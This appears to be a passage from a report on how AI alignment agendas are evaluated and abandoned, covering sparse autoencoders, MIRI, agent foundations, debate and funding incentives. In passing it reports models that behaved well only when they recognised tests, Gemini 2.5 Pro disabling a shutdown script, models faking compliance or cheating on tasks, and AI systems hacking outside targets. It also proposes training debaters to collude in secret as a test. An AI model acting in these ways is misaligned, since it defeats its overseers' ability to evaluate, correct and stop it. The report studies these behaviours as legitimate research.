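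He suggested that a fair test would let people use their understanding of the features. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They identified and removed the features related to gender, without the labelled examples that a probe would need to separate gender from profession. He conceded that deleting gendered words also worked well on that task, which made the demonstration less impressive.

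Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the probing experiment was only one factor in his change of mind, along with the other failed applications and the flaws in SAEs. He argued that if people justify SAEs on practical grounds, SAEs should be useful for tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been content if SAEs had come a close second, but the size of the gap suggested to him that either harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or the SAEs had failed to find it.

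Marks is right that the result is weak evidence about whether SAEs find real structure, but the team only had to decide whether improving them was the best use of its time. His objection matters more for the choice of test tasks. A task with plenty of labels favours probes, while the strongest argument for SAEs concerns dangers for which nobody has labels, so no single comparison on labelled data can settle whether SAEs are useful for those dangers.

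The exchange also showed that people had wanted different things from SAEs. Marks had never expected them to give a complete and accurate account of a model and was happy to treat them as an elaborate way of grouping activations. He accepted that people who had hoped for such an account should now change their minds considerably. He also thought that SAEs losing to a probe should lower confidence in interpretability as a whole, since a probe used only as a classifier explains nothing about how the model works.

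### Applying the criterion to every project

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* turned this experience into general advice. It announced that the team was moving away from its earlier aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team now wants each project to have a "North Star" goal that would clearly help make very capable AI safe, and a proxy task that measures progress towards that goal. Success on a good proxy task would persuade the researchers that they had come closer to the goal.

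By that standard, the team judged its own SAE work harshly. It had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity without knowing what a given improvement meant. An SAE with no error would be extremely useful, but nobody could say what one with 10% less error would let people do. The team felt that in the first six months after the Anthropic paper that sparked its interest, it had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation readable. It learned much more from trying to use them.

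Its main example comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that corresponded to this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They got the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the same case to argue for simple methods. He had already called himself a "big convert to probes" in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

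Google DeepMind advises starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing a new one only when these fail. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. After the team clarified in the prompt that shutting down took priority, the model always complied, and the investigation ended without a study of its internals.

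The team recommends that researchers who begin from curiosity set a time limit. It aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working and to drop it if there are no encouraging signs. When time runs out, the researchers look for a proxy task on which their insight makes a difference, and they move on if they can't find one. They may extend the limit only once, for a fixed time. The team also recommends discussing the decision with someone outside the project.

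A time limit will also end some projects that would have succeeded. The DeepMind team describes an Anthropic project in which researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. They then found a direction that seemed to represent the model's role as an assistant, which led to practical tests. The DeepMind team admits that the project might have failed if it had started with a proxy task. It attributes the success partly to the Anthropic group's access to new models and partly to the group's unusually good judgement about what to pursue. The second reason doesn't help other researchers much, because most who persist with an idea believe their judgement is good.

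Proxy tasks can also mislead. In the team's example, a lie detector that works only when a model outputs "I should lie now" would pass a test built from such cases but miss strategic deception. One commenter pointed out that some methods may work today only because current models do not resist them. He preferred to build artificial models with the troublesome properties that future models might have. The team thinks such models are useful for testing a specific prediction, but that open-ended study of them may reveal only their own quirks. Where no reasonable proxy exists yet, the team usually recommends waiting until AI systems are advanced enough to provide one, which is risky for any problem that must be solved before then.

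### Defending full understanding

A few days later Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the aim that the DeepMind team had given up. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* he writes that a programmer looking for a bug can print a few values at a time and guess what is wrong, or use a debugger to see directly what the program is doing. Using the debugger often shows that several assumptions were false. Gao thinks that fully understanding neural networks would help in the same way when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as they might if a model were scheming.

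He also argues that understanding lasts longer. People who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working, and very capable AI will probably differ a lot from current models.

Gao agrees that a field needs feedback, but he thinks it can come from measures of understanding. One is to replace a model's activations with the values a written explanation predicts and check whether the model performs as well. Another is to disable everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. As evidence of progress, he cites a circuit published in 2022 that needed more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. His group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, it did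 so by training new models that were easier to interpret, so the results are harder to compare with earlier work on existing models.

One critic replied in the comments that full understanding is probably impossible, because a person cannot keep all the detail of a large model in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model changed the answer. The critic still wanted the work to continue, since it was more likely than most to apply to very different AI systems. Gao also writes that full understanding "might not even be possible", but defends pursuing it as a bet with a large payoff.

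In the comments on the Google DeepMind post, Richard Ngo criticised choosing research by its expected impact. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries and wants part of the field to continue it, though its members disagree about how much of it there should be. They argue that too many interpretability researchers already prefer such work, so an additional researcher should probably do something more practical.

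A further criticism, made in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, is that interpretability has overhead that black-box methods avoid, so if a field adopts the DeepMind standard, the projects that survive are those that beat the baseline, whether or not they led to any understanding. This is a real danger if every group uses the same test, but a smaller one if only one team does and others, such as Gao's, continue to use different measures.

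The main disagreement is therefore about what counts as progress. The DeepMind team wants to judge ambitious work by what it achieves on practical tasks. Gao wants increasingly strict measures of understanding, but he acknowledges that all existing methods score zero on the strictest ones. Because the strictest measures can't yet distinguish better methods from worse ones, researchers have to use weaker measures, several of which turned out in 2026 to be unreliable for SAEs.

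### What happened to sparse autoencoders afterwards

SAE research continued after the DeepMind team changed its plans. Arb Research's survey lists 44 outputs on SAEs in 2025 and only three on pragmatic interpretability. This gap overstates the difference in effort, since the survey estimates that 30 to 60 people work full-time on the pragmatic approach. The DeepMind team also published its manifesto only weeks before the survey appeared, and many of the year's SAE papers must have been started before March. Still, the counts provide no evidence that the rest of the field also moved away from SAEs.

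Research on SAEs continued in 2026. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) and *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) both propose fixes for flaws that the DeepMind team had named. *Mood Matters* (2026), a study of how grammar can undermine safety training, uses SAEs to look for relevant features and describes them as a common means of discovery.

The results on whether SAEs find a model's real concepts were discouraging. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features so they could check which ones an SAE recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four leading designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs mainly recovered the most common features, which is a problem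 for anyone hoping to discover rare and dangerous concepts.

The same group then trained SAEs on real models but fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to their starting values. These restricted SAEs scored almost as well as normal ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on a test of whether features are interpretable, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted changes to the model. A good score on these tests is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses. The results don't prove that SAEs learn nothing, because the restricted versions could still train their other parts.

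Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that the usefulness of SAEs depended heavily on the task and the baseline. In one comparison of methods for controlling which language a model answers in, a simple direction computed from the original activations scored 84.5, while one computed from SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. In classification, some studies that favoured SAEs had compared them with probes that used only the last word of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave ordinary probes the whole text, the SAEs' advantage shrank. Lamsiyah and colleagues still see a role for SAEs in exploration, where researchers don't yet know what they are looking for.

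These findings mostly support the DeepMind team's judgement. SAEs remain useful for suggesting hypotheses, and simpler methods are usually better once someone knows what to look for. The decision was also easy to reverse, since other groups retained the expertise and the team still used SAEs.

It would be hard for the DeepMind team to tell when to return to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team had cited Matryoshka SAEs, a design that seemed to reduce feature absorption, as a sign that researchers could fix the core flaws. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the measures in the standard test suite and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. At some settings, both gave an SAE a lower score the longer it trained. Only seven of 34 scores could reliably distinguish four variants of the Matryoshka design, and four of those seven measured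 only reconstruction. The most dependable measure of quality used probes on 113 datasets and came from Kantamneni and colleagues, whose results had helped persuade the DeepMind team to move away from SAEs. Chanin did not audit the measure of absorption, so it may still show progress on that flaw. To judge improvements in overall quality, a team considering a return would do better to repeat its own test on harmful intent than to rely on the published scores.

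## Judging an agenda by whether it addresses the hardest problem

Google DeepMind's team judged sparse autoencoders by what they could do with an existing model. Some researchers think no such test can settle which agendas to keep, because the difficulties they fear most will appear only in far more capable systems. They instead use the hard-problem test, under which an agenda deserves support only if it addresses what would make very capable AI difficult to align.

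The best-known use of this test comes from Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he went through a range of research proposals to explain why he thought the field was neglecting its central problem. MIRI had recently given up on its own main project.

### The sharp left turn

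Soares expects an AI system to become generally capable quite suddenly at some point, as skills it learned on some tasks carry over to almost all others. He calls this the sharp left turn. He expects the system's good behaviour to carry over much less well, and thinks the change will probably break many of the properties that made the system look safe. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and it produced brains that also worked for farming, physics and space travel. But it did not produce a lasting desire to have as many descendants as possible, and people invented contraception.

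In his preceding post, *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares says he thinks the technical problem of aiming an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what people can do, at any goal is harder than the moral problem of deciding what the goal should be. He denies that the technical problem is extraordinarily difficult. He is pessimistic largely because almost nobody seems to be working on the parts he considers central, so he cares a lot about how researchers spend their time.

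One agenda Soares criticized was eliciting latent knowledge, pursued by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded. ARC wanted to train a "reporter" alongside an AI system to state honestly what the system knew, even when people could not check. Soares objected that the reporter would probably stop working just as the system's abilities began to grow rapidly. Christiano replied that this seemed to amount to saying that ARC might fail. At most, he thought, it repeated the point that a system may gain knowledge in ways other than its original training, so the reporter would have to keep up with those too.

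Soares was kinder to John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds tend to arrive at the same basic concepts. But he objected to how Wentworth used the idea, and wrote an imaginary conversation in which Wentworth admits to spending most of his time on a different question from the one Soares thought promising.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had raised a similar objection to iterated amplification, an earlier proposal by Christiano to build a more capable system out of many individually safe AI systems that imitate people. Yudkowsky thought the hard part was hidden in the interactions between the components, and Richard Ngo broadly agrees with him in *What just happened?*. Christiano has applied the same test to MIRI's work. He could see agent foundations addressing the central difficulties, rather than postponing them, only if the field gave up large-scale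 machine learning.

Christiano and Soares could not agree on what would count as a clear argument. Christiano described his work as writing down algorithms, listing what would have to be true for them to succeed, and searching for cases where they fail. He found Soares's arguments for the difficulty of alignment too vague to engage with, but acknowledged that Soares could reasonably say the same of ARC's hopes.

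### What the test assumes

The test assumes that some difficulty will defeat every effort that does not address it, so work on any agenda that leaves it out is wasted. This reasoning is valid, but the test works only if its user is right about which difficulty is decisive, because a user who is wrong will close useful agendas and keep useless ones.

A user of the test also has to be very confident that the hardest problem will arise. Suppose a funder is 70% sure that the sharp left turn will happen. An agenda aimed at it would lower the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points if the turn happens and do nothing otherwise. An ordinary agenda would lower the risk by ten points if there is no turn and do nothing if there is. The agenda aimed at the turn lowers the expected risk by 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points, and the ordinary one lowers it by 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. The funder would have to be more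 than 83% sure of the turn to prefer the agenda that passes the test. Soares could reply that ten points is too generous, because companies would probably fix the ordinary problems without help. That is a fair objection, but it rests on a claim about companies that the test can't establish.

The exchange between Soares and Christiano over ARC's reporter shows another weakness of this test. Soares meant that the agenda did not address the hard part, which is a reason to stop funding it. Christiano took him to mean that it addressed the hard part and might fail, which is true of anything ambitious. An outsider would have needed to understand the proposal almost as well as they did to judge who was right.

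People can also disagree about what the hard part was. One critic of MIRI imagined a robot that reliably follows instructions, respects moral limits and lets people switch it off. He predicted that many of MIRI's sympathisers would say this had never been the hard part, and that the hard part had always been about systems far beyond human intelligence. MIRI's defenders think its position has been consistent. Here too, predictions written down in advance would help a funder.

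### What MIRI tried

MIRI had long chosen its own research this way. According to *What just happened?*, Soares explained in 2015 that MIRI guided its work by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. This led to agent foundations. Standard models of an agent, for example, assume a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings, with inputs and outputs passing across it. In Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, that boundary depends on how one divides up the situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism deals with an agent whose hypotheses may not include the truth.

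In 2017 MIRI began a separate and mostly secret project, which became its largest. MIRI wanted new foundations for building AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small corrections. At the end of 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

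Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, whether the subject was too difficult, or whether the underlying theory was flawed. Another team could retry a badly executed project, and a difficult subject might need more people or time, but nobody should continue with a flawed theory. MIRI stopped the project without finding out which explanation was right, because it thought AGI was close enough that a slow project was not worth continuing even if the theory was sound.

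MIRI's leaders were prepared to stop their project without a better plan to move to, because they were working to a deadline. Lakatos thought scientists should eliminate a programme only when they had a superior rival. MIRI's leaders said that losing faith in their own project had not made them more hopeful about other people's. MIRI was not short of money when it made this decision. It had received about $6.4 million in 2020 and had just been awarded a further grant of $563,000, and it did not hold its usual winter fundraiser.

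In this report's terms, MIRI deprioritised the project. Some staff left, some moved to other experiments, and some tried to rescue it, because Soares and others still had hope for the theory. Secrecy made it hard for outsiders to do the same, and they could not study the attempt to judge which of Soares's three explanations was correct. Readers who saw only the summary in MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) would have learned even less, since it reported "less concrete progress than we expected".

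The MIRI project that failed was the set of research directions it started in 2017, not agent foundations. In an online discussion of the 2020 report, a MIRI representative clarified that the institute was scaling back the 2017 directions and still working on agent foundations. The same report lists Garrabrant's and Kosoy's results as highlights of the year.

The larger change came in 2024, when Malo Bourgon (2024), by then MIRI's leader, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI expected to put policy and communications ahead of research. Its agent foundations team later left, but Ngo (2026) reports in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* that the former members are still doing valuable work. Newer groups such as Dovetail have joined them in this work, though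 *Agent Foundations*, an essay responding to a Dovetail post, finds no agreement on how it relates to mathematics and science.

### Whether people took MIRI's exit as a verdict

In the comments on a 2024 post about the state of the field, one reader claimed that people had taken MIRI's exit to mean that every similar approach had failed. If so, the inference was poor. MIRI's failed project was a particular attempt to replace gradient descent, and its 2024 decision was a judgement about the time available. Neither shows that a mathematical theory of agents is impossible or useless.

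Some people read MIRI's decision broadly, and they had reason to, because Bourgon's statement covered all alignment research, including work MIRI had never done. One reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* agreed that researchers were very unlikely to solve technical alignment in time, and concluded that people would have to slow AI development if they could not speed up alignment. This reader took MIRI's exit as a verdict on technical alignment in general, which is broader than the commenter's claim.

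The claim is a weaker explanation of why agent foundations stayed small. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, had doubts long before MIRI stopped. According to Ngo, Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2017 were $3.75 million to MIRI, almost $10 million to groups connected with universities, and $30 million to OpenAI, so MIRI received about 9% of the total. One reason a programme officer gave at the time was that agent foundations had little support among AI researchers. People who already doubted the agenda may have taken MIRI's later exit as confirmation.

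### Ngo's case for deep scientific work

Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before taking up agent foundations, argues in his retrospective that the alignment field started out trying to build a new science and gradually settled for improving existing systems. He asks what kind of knowledge could help with an event that nobody can rehearse. Scientific theories sometimes hold in conditions very different from those in which people discovered them. Newton based his laws on falling bodies and the orbits of planets and moons, and engineers still use them to steer spacecraft. We have no comparable reason to expect that a training method that makes a current model more polite will work on a superintelligent one.

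Ngo argues that if researchers give up on that kind of theory, most of their influence on the future will come through side effects they can't predict. He thinks this has already happened. At OpenAI, researchers motivated by alignment developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. They also worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the web. ChatGPT grew out of both projects, and its launch brought many billions of dollars into AI development. Christiano, who helped develop the feedback method, denies that it was very important for ChatGPT. Ngo replies that in OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a model trained with the method to those of a model over 100 times larger.

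Ngo also gives an example of theory that proved useful. Alignment researchers were discussing situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, when mainstream machine learning had no place for the concept. He points out that researchers now need it to describe language models. He thinks the alignment field wasted years translating such ideas into the terms of mainstream machine learning instead of developing them further.

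Ngo considers agent foundations the only subfield that is reliably good to promote in general, because it is the only one that consistently aims at new concepts of this depth. He sees similar promise in parts of interpretability but can't separate them cleanly from the parts that might speed up AI development. He also thinks Christiano was wrong to assume that a theory of intelligence would be useful only to someone building AI in a completely different way. Ngo hopes to use such a theory to align ordinary neural networks. He acknowledges that he has a personal stake in the matter, but adds that he was dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in the field.

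### Objections from people who know the work

One early contributor to agent foundations, whose work provided the main result of a paper on cooperation between programs that can read each other's code, enjoys the subject as Ngo does but sees little connection between it and the AI systems that companies are now building. He considers it an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy, and leaves it to others to decide whether it deserves money. His view carries some weight because he had good reason to claim more for the field. It suggests that two decades of work have not yet produced the connection to neural networks that Ngo hopes for, though it doesn't refute Ngo, who is interested in what a future theory could do.

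Another critic argued that intelligence may be too complicated for a theory like those of physics, in which case any such theory would need absurdly simplified assumptions. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton and about life before Darwin. He is right that a subject often looks messy until someone finds the right concepts. But his examples are all successes, and he conceded that some fields have stayed messy. A funder would need to know how often the search for a simple theory fails, and nobody in the discussion gave a figure.

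*Did the alignment community underestimate its power?*, a reply to Ngo, accepts that alignment researchers had better concepts than their rivals but disagrees about how they won the argument. It argues that new concepts rarely displace old ones without testable results. In physics, one such result came from the Michelson–Morley experiment, which failed to detect the Earth's motion through a supposed medium for light. In alignment, in its account, the evidence that proved the theorists right came from language models, built by engineers, that faked compliance or cheated on their tasks. The reply also criticises the theory for assuming that agents have unlimited computing power and can inspect one another's code, since a real agent has to choose its next action quickly with limited resources.

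Readers also disagreed about the lesson of steam engines. One argued that engineers had steam engines more than a century before physicists had thermodynamics, so theory may have to wait until there is something to measure. Another pointed out that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's discoveries about heat. The history fits a field in which theory sometimes precedes engineering and sometimes follows it. That counts against both closing agent foundations and Ngo's decision to single it out.

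The phrase "reliably good" is the weakest part of Ngo's case. Several readers asked why deep theory would help alignment more than it helped companies build stronger AI. If scientific ideas generalise further than engineering, those companies should benefit too. One reader contrasted atomic physics with penicillin, which came from tinkering and has done far more obvious good. Ngo replied that he had intuitions about why agent foundations favours alignment, but acknowledged a deep gap in his argument that he still had to fill.

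Ngo also acknowledges that it is often hard to tell at the time whether conceptual work is any good. A grants committee might therefore accept that the field needs more work of this kind and still have no way to choose between two proposals. It is also unclear what counts as agent foundations. When a reader listed promising research outside the agenda, including a theory of agents based on causal diagrams, Ngo said that at least two of the items belonged to it. He has given good reasons to continue the agenda, but much weaker ones to rank it above everything else.

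### When the hard problem looks smaller

Researchers can also abandon an agenda because they think the problem it was meant to solve is no longer hard. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who saw no point in continuing speculative alignment work, told Transformer that training on human writing gives models a fairly natural understanding of human values. He also expects people to have many chances to correct mistakes. He argues that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, because models are so expensive to build, improve slowly during training and have progressed very smoothly so far.

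*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* describes today's models as nice and somewhat naive. As developers apply more reinforcement learning, the models mostly get better at doing what the developers intended, although critics expected this training to produce strange goals. Those who expect alignment by default also argue that each aligned model can help to align and monitor its successor, which will be only slightly more capable.

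This reasoning has the same form as Soares's but starts from the opposite premise. Speculative work on unseen failures is valuable if people might not recover from the first serious one. If they can see each failure and recover from it, they can wait for failures to appear and study them directly. Garriga-Alonso's decision therefore depends on there being no sharp left turn, and smooth progress so far is only modest evidence that there won't be one.

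The researchers Transformer interviewed for the other side accept much of the good news. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agrees that companies can improve their safeguards a little with each model. But he says the companies are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, thinks the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people, which no one has any experience doing yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects many methods to fail once models far exceed human ability.

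David Dalrymple's estimate is a weaker argument for stopping than it appears. It is conditional on alignment research making no further progress, and even 5%, the bottom of his new range, is higher than some estimates for nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics combined. A funder also needs to know how much of the remaining risk more research would remove, which the estimate doesn't measure. Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. Dalrymple is optimistic about using AI systems to oversee other AI systems, but somebody still has to develop the methods for that.

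Other writers have become more hopeful but don't think the work is finished. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* judges alignment harder than developing the steam engine but probably easier than the Apollo programme. Its rough guess is that researchers are 10–20% of the way there and not on course to finish in time. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) rejects both the idea that current models are aligned well enough to take over alignment research and the idea that the field is waiting for one clever insight, which counts against Garriga-Alonso's position and Ngo's. It calls for ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to instructions.

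Garriga-Alonso left his job in December 2025, and Dalrymple revised his estimate the following month. Later in 2026, a reader said that technical safety research had become surprisingly good. Ngo found this bizarre after a series of incidents in which AI systems had hacked outside targets on their own. Those incidents count against the claim that models simply get better at following their developers' intentions, although they were not a sharp left turn. They therefore also count against retiring an agenda because of one reassuring year.

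### Two tests of debate

Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, is a good agenda for comparing the hard-problem test with the DeepMind team's proxy tasks. Geoffrey Irving proposed it around the time iterated amplification was attracting attention, and Ngo thinks the two may be equivalent. Even MIRI's 2020 report lists two variants of debate, both by Hubinger, who worked there at the time.

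Someone with Soares's expectations would probably reject debate, which is safe only if each system keeps trying to expose the other's mistakes. Training rewards that behaviour, but after a sharp left turn the two systems might prefer to cooperate and mislead the judge. Yudkowsky's complaint about amplification also applies, because debate depends on the AI systems interacting well, and the proposal assumes that they will. The reply to Ngo similarly concludes that this whole family of methods will probably fail if alignment turns out to be near the difficult end of a published ten-level scale.

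A proxy-task test would leave out all of this at first. Researchers could ask judges questions about a long document that only the debaters can read. For baselines, they could have the same judges answer with advice from a single AI system, or with no help. Debate would pass if the judges were correct clearly more often after hearing both sides than in the baselines. Greenblatt told Transformer that simple methods of this general type had worked better than he expected, although people had put less effort into them than he had hoped.

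If debate passed the experiment, a funder who relied on proxy tasks would renew the grant and one who shared Soares's view would not, even though they could agree on every result. The first funder wants a method for supervising AI systems of roughly human ability, perhaps while those systems do alignment research. The second wants a method that still works on systems far beyond human ability. The second would therefore fund agent foundations, which aims at that more distant problem, while the first would not, because it offers nothing to measure on a current model.

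If debate failed, the two views would differ much less. Judges who are misled by today's debaters are unlikely to do better against stronger ones, so a clear failure would count against debate on either view, unless the researchers had trained the debaters badly. The experiment is therefore worth running even for someone who would not find a success convincing.

Researchers could also design a proxy task around Soares's objection by secretly training two debaters to collude and seeing whether the judge notices. They could then repeat the test with stronger debaters and the same judge. If the judge caught the weaker pairs and missed the stronger ones, the results would show roughly how far debate can be trusted. If the judge caught all of them, Soares could still answer that the researchers had chosen how the debaters would collude, and that a system past the sharp left turn would find its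 own way to do it.

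## How money, recruitment and expert rankings decide which agendas survive

Few agendas undergo a test as direct as a collusion test for debate. They usually grow or shrink depending on which problems researchers choose, which students mentors choose and which grants funders renew, so an agenda can end without anyone judging it to be wrong.

John Wentworth, whose use of natural abstractions Soares had criticised, tried to explain the pattern in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He had hoped the field would settle on a paradigm and then progress much faster, but by the end of 2024 he had all but given up that hope. A paradigm of sorts had formed, but he thought it favoured easy problems over those humanity's survival might depend on. He calls this "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

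### Alice and Bob

Wentworth imagines two computer science graduates new to the field, each with a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem behind ARC's "reporter". After a few months she understands much better why it is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate. In the same time he gets small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him.

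If Alice had stayed, her funders would also have been right to conclude that she had produced nothing. Everyone in the story acts reasonably. Funders can easily see Bob's results but can hardly measure whether they make very capable AI any safer, so they reward what they can see. One commenter added that people in Alice's position rarely write up their failures, so others hear only about the projects that worked.

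Some invented figures show how strong this effect can be. Suppose 100 newcomers with six-month grants split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one. In each grant period, a researcher has a 30% chance of a visible result on the hard problem and an 80% chance on the easy one, and funders renew only the grants that produced a result. After three rounds, 50 × 0.3³ ≈ 1.4 people are left on the hard problem and 50 × 0.8³ ≈ 26 on the easy one. If funders instead gave eighteen-month grants and required one result in the whole period, 50 × (1 − 0.7³) ≈ 33 people would be left on the hard problem and 50 × (1 − 0.2³) ≈ 50 on the easy one. The hard problem's share would be about 40% instead of 5%, without anyone having changed their mind about either problem.

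One researcher who replied to *The Field of AI Alignment* thought that almost all junior researchers had an incentive to keep producing papers for longer than they should. The same researcher said that short grants had delayed their own decision to stop. Another commenter, who was involved with MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, wanted to let some participants explore for a year or two without a six-month grant deadline.

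Wentworth points out that the model works equally well if the easy problems are the right ones. He believes they are mostly the wrong ones, but he relies on his earlier essays and Soares's post for this rather than arguing it again. The model therefore explains how a field could lose a good agenda, but it is not evidence that this has happened in AI safety.

Wentworth applies the same reasoning to companies. He imagines a chief executive who wants to build AGI first and also needs a safety strategy. The executive consults two thinkers, clearly modelled on Yudkowsky and Christiano. The first thinks that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing to build AGI, while a generous reader could stretch the second's views to allow it. The executive adopts a version of the second thinker's views that is even more favourable to racing. A later reviewer who disliked most of the essay agreed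 that the companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy.

His other explanation, which has less support, is psychological. He thinks newcomers often glimpse the central difficulty, see no way to begin, and move to easier work before they have really considered the difficulty. Two readers disagreed about whether this happens, and neither offered more than personal experience. One doubted it because people in the field win approval for pointing out new difficulties. The other insisted that it does happen, and said that five years earlier people had openly admitted to choosing easier work because they needed to earn a living.

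### Sound priorities, or the wrong ones?

The main reply to Wentworth was that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation by tractability. A commenter pointed out that theorists disagree about which parts of the problem are hard. The lists of core problems Wentworth linked to all differ, and Christiano once listed 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's list. Most people must therefore be wrong about which part is hard, and a researcher who refuses to give up may spend years on something irrelevant. The commenter guessed that such stubbornness had historically done as much harm as streetlighting, and noted that many leading agendas of 2018 had made little progress.

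Another commenter disputed the example itself, arguing that the known objections to ELK and debate concern the worst case and do not rule out a combination of imperfect methods that works well enough. On this view, Bob may be making real progress, and Alice may have stopped at the first apparent obstacle.

The point about tractability is a good defence of Alice's decision but a weaker one of the field's. She has one career and should spend it where she can achieve something. But if every newcomer makes the same reasonable choice, nobody is left working on ELK, even if most of them think somebody should be.

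Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who later defended full understanding in interpretability, replied that most work in any field is poor and that a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth accepted this but thought alignment was worse off because its most popular work was poor. Gao answered that the same had been true of AI. For years researchers looked down on making models larger, many academics disliked GPT-2, and almost nobody noticed the paper that set out how performance improves with scale. The two agreed about interpretability, which Wentworth thought might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have. Gao's examples are evidence against treating popularity as a sign of quality, but they also show that an unpopular approach can win once its results are strong enough.

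Wentworth's claims about recruitment are the easiest to check, and some of them look wrong. He blamed university clubs connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, for bringing in fairly typical science undergraduates. The core problems, he said, need roughly the technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. The commenter from MATS answered that only about 20% of participants in its last four or so programmes had been undergraduates. Around half of those accepted were students of some kind, and the rest were working professionals. Applicants came mainly through personal recommendations, followed by posts on X, an introductory course, the LessWrong forum and 80,000 Hours. Student groups ranked below all of these.

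MATS finds its applicants mainly through personal recommendations, not student clubs. The people making those recommendations are already in the field and are likely to recommend newcomers who share their interests, which would favour established agendas even if every recruit were excellent.

According to one comment about teaching, BlueDot, which runs a widely recommended introductory course, had dropped its module on agent foundations entirely. Three fifths of its short course on why alignment is difficult, also according to the comment, consisted of articles about training models with human or AI feedback. BlueDot may have had good reasons, but a newcomer who takes the course may never learn that agent foundations is an option, so the agenda loses potential recruits who have never considered it.

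### The people who choose

Several kinds of organisation decide which agendas survive. AI companies have the most capable models and pay many of the field's salaries. One participant has guessed that they employ more than half of the field's talent. Researchers outside the companies usually need grants, and very few foundations make large ones.

The largest of these is Coefficient Giving. In 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it invited proposals in 21 areas of technical research and wanted to spend $40 million on them (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025, *Expert Survey*), an average of about $1.9 million per area. Researchers whose work fits none of these areas have to persuade the funder that its list is incomplete before they can argue for their own project.

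In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. This gave researchers a large public funder, but it is not entirely separate from AI companies, since its backers include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

Such funders helped the AI control agenda grow. It started at Redwood Research, a small non-profit. O'Brien and colleagues name three philanthropic funders behind its work: Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind and staff at the AI Security Institute later endorsed the approach. Once organisations like these support an agenda, no single foundation can end it, but two or three funding refusals might have ended AI control in its early years.

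Training programmes decide which newcomers get as far as applying for a grant. MATS says it supports a "diverse portfolio" of agendas that might work in different possible futures. The work it has supported includes interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, governance, and even Wentworth's own research. This is good evidence that MATS does not impose a single view. But it can train students only in agendas that established researchers are willing to supervise.

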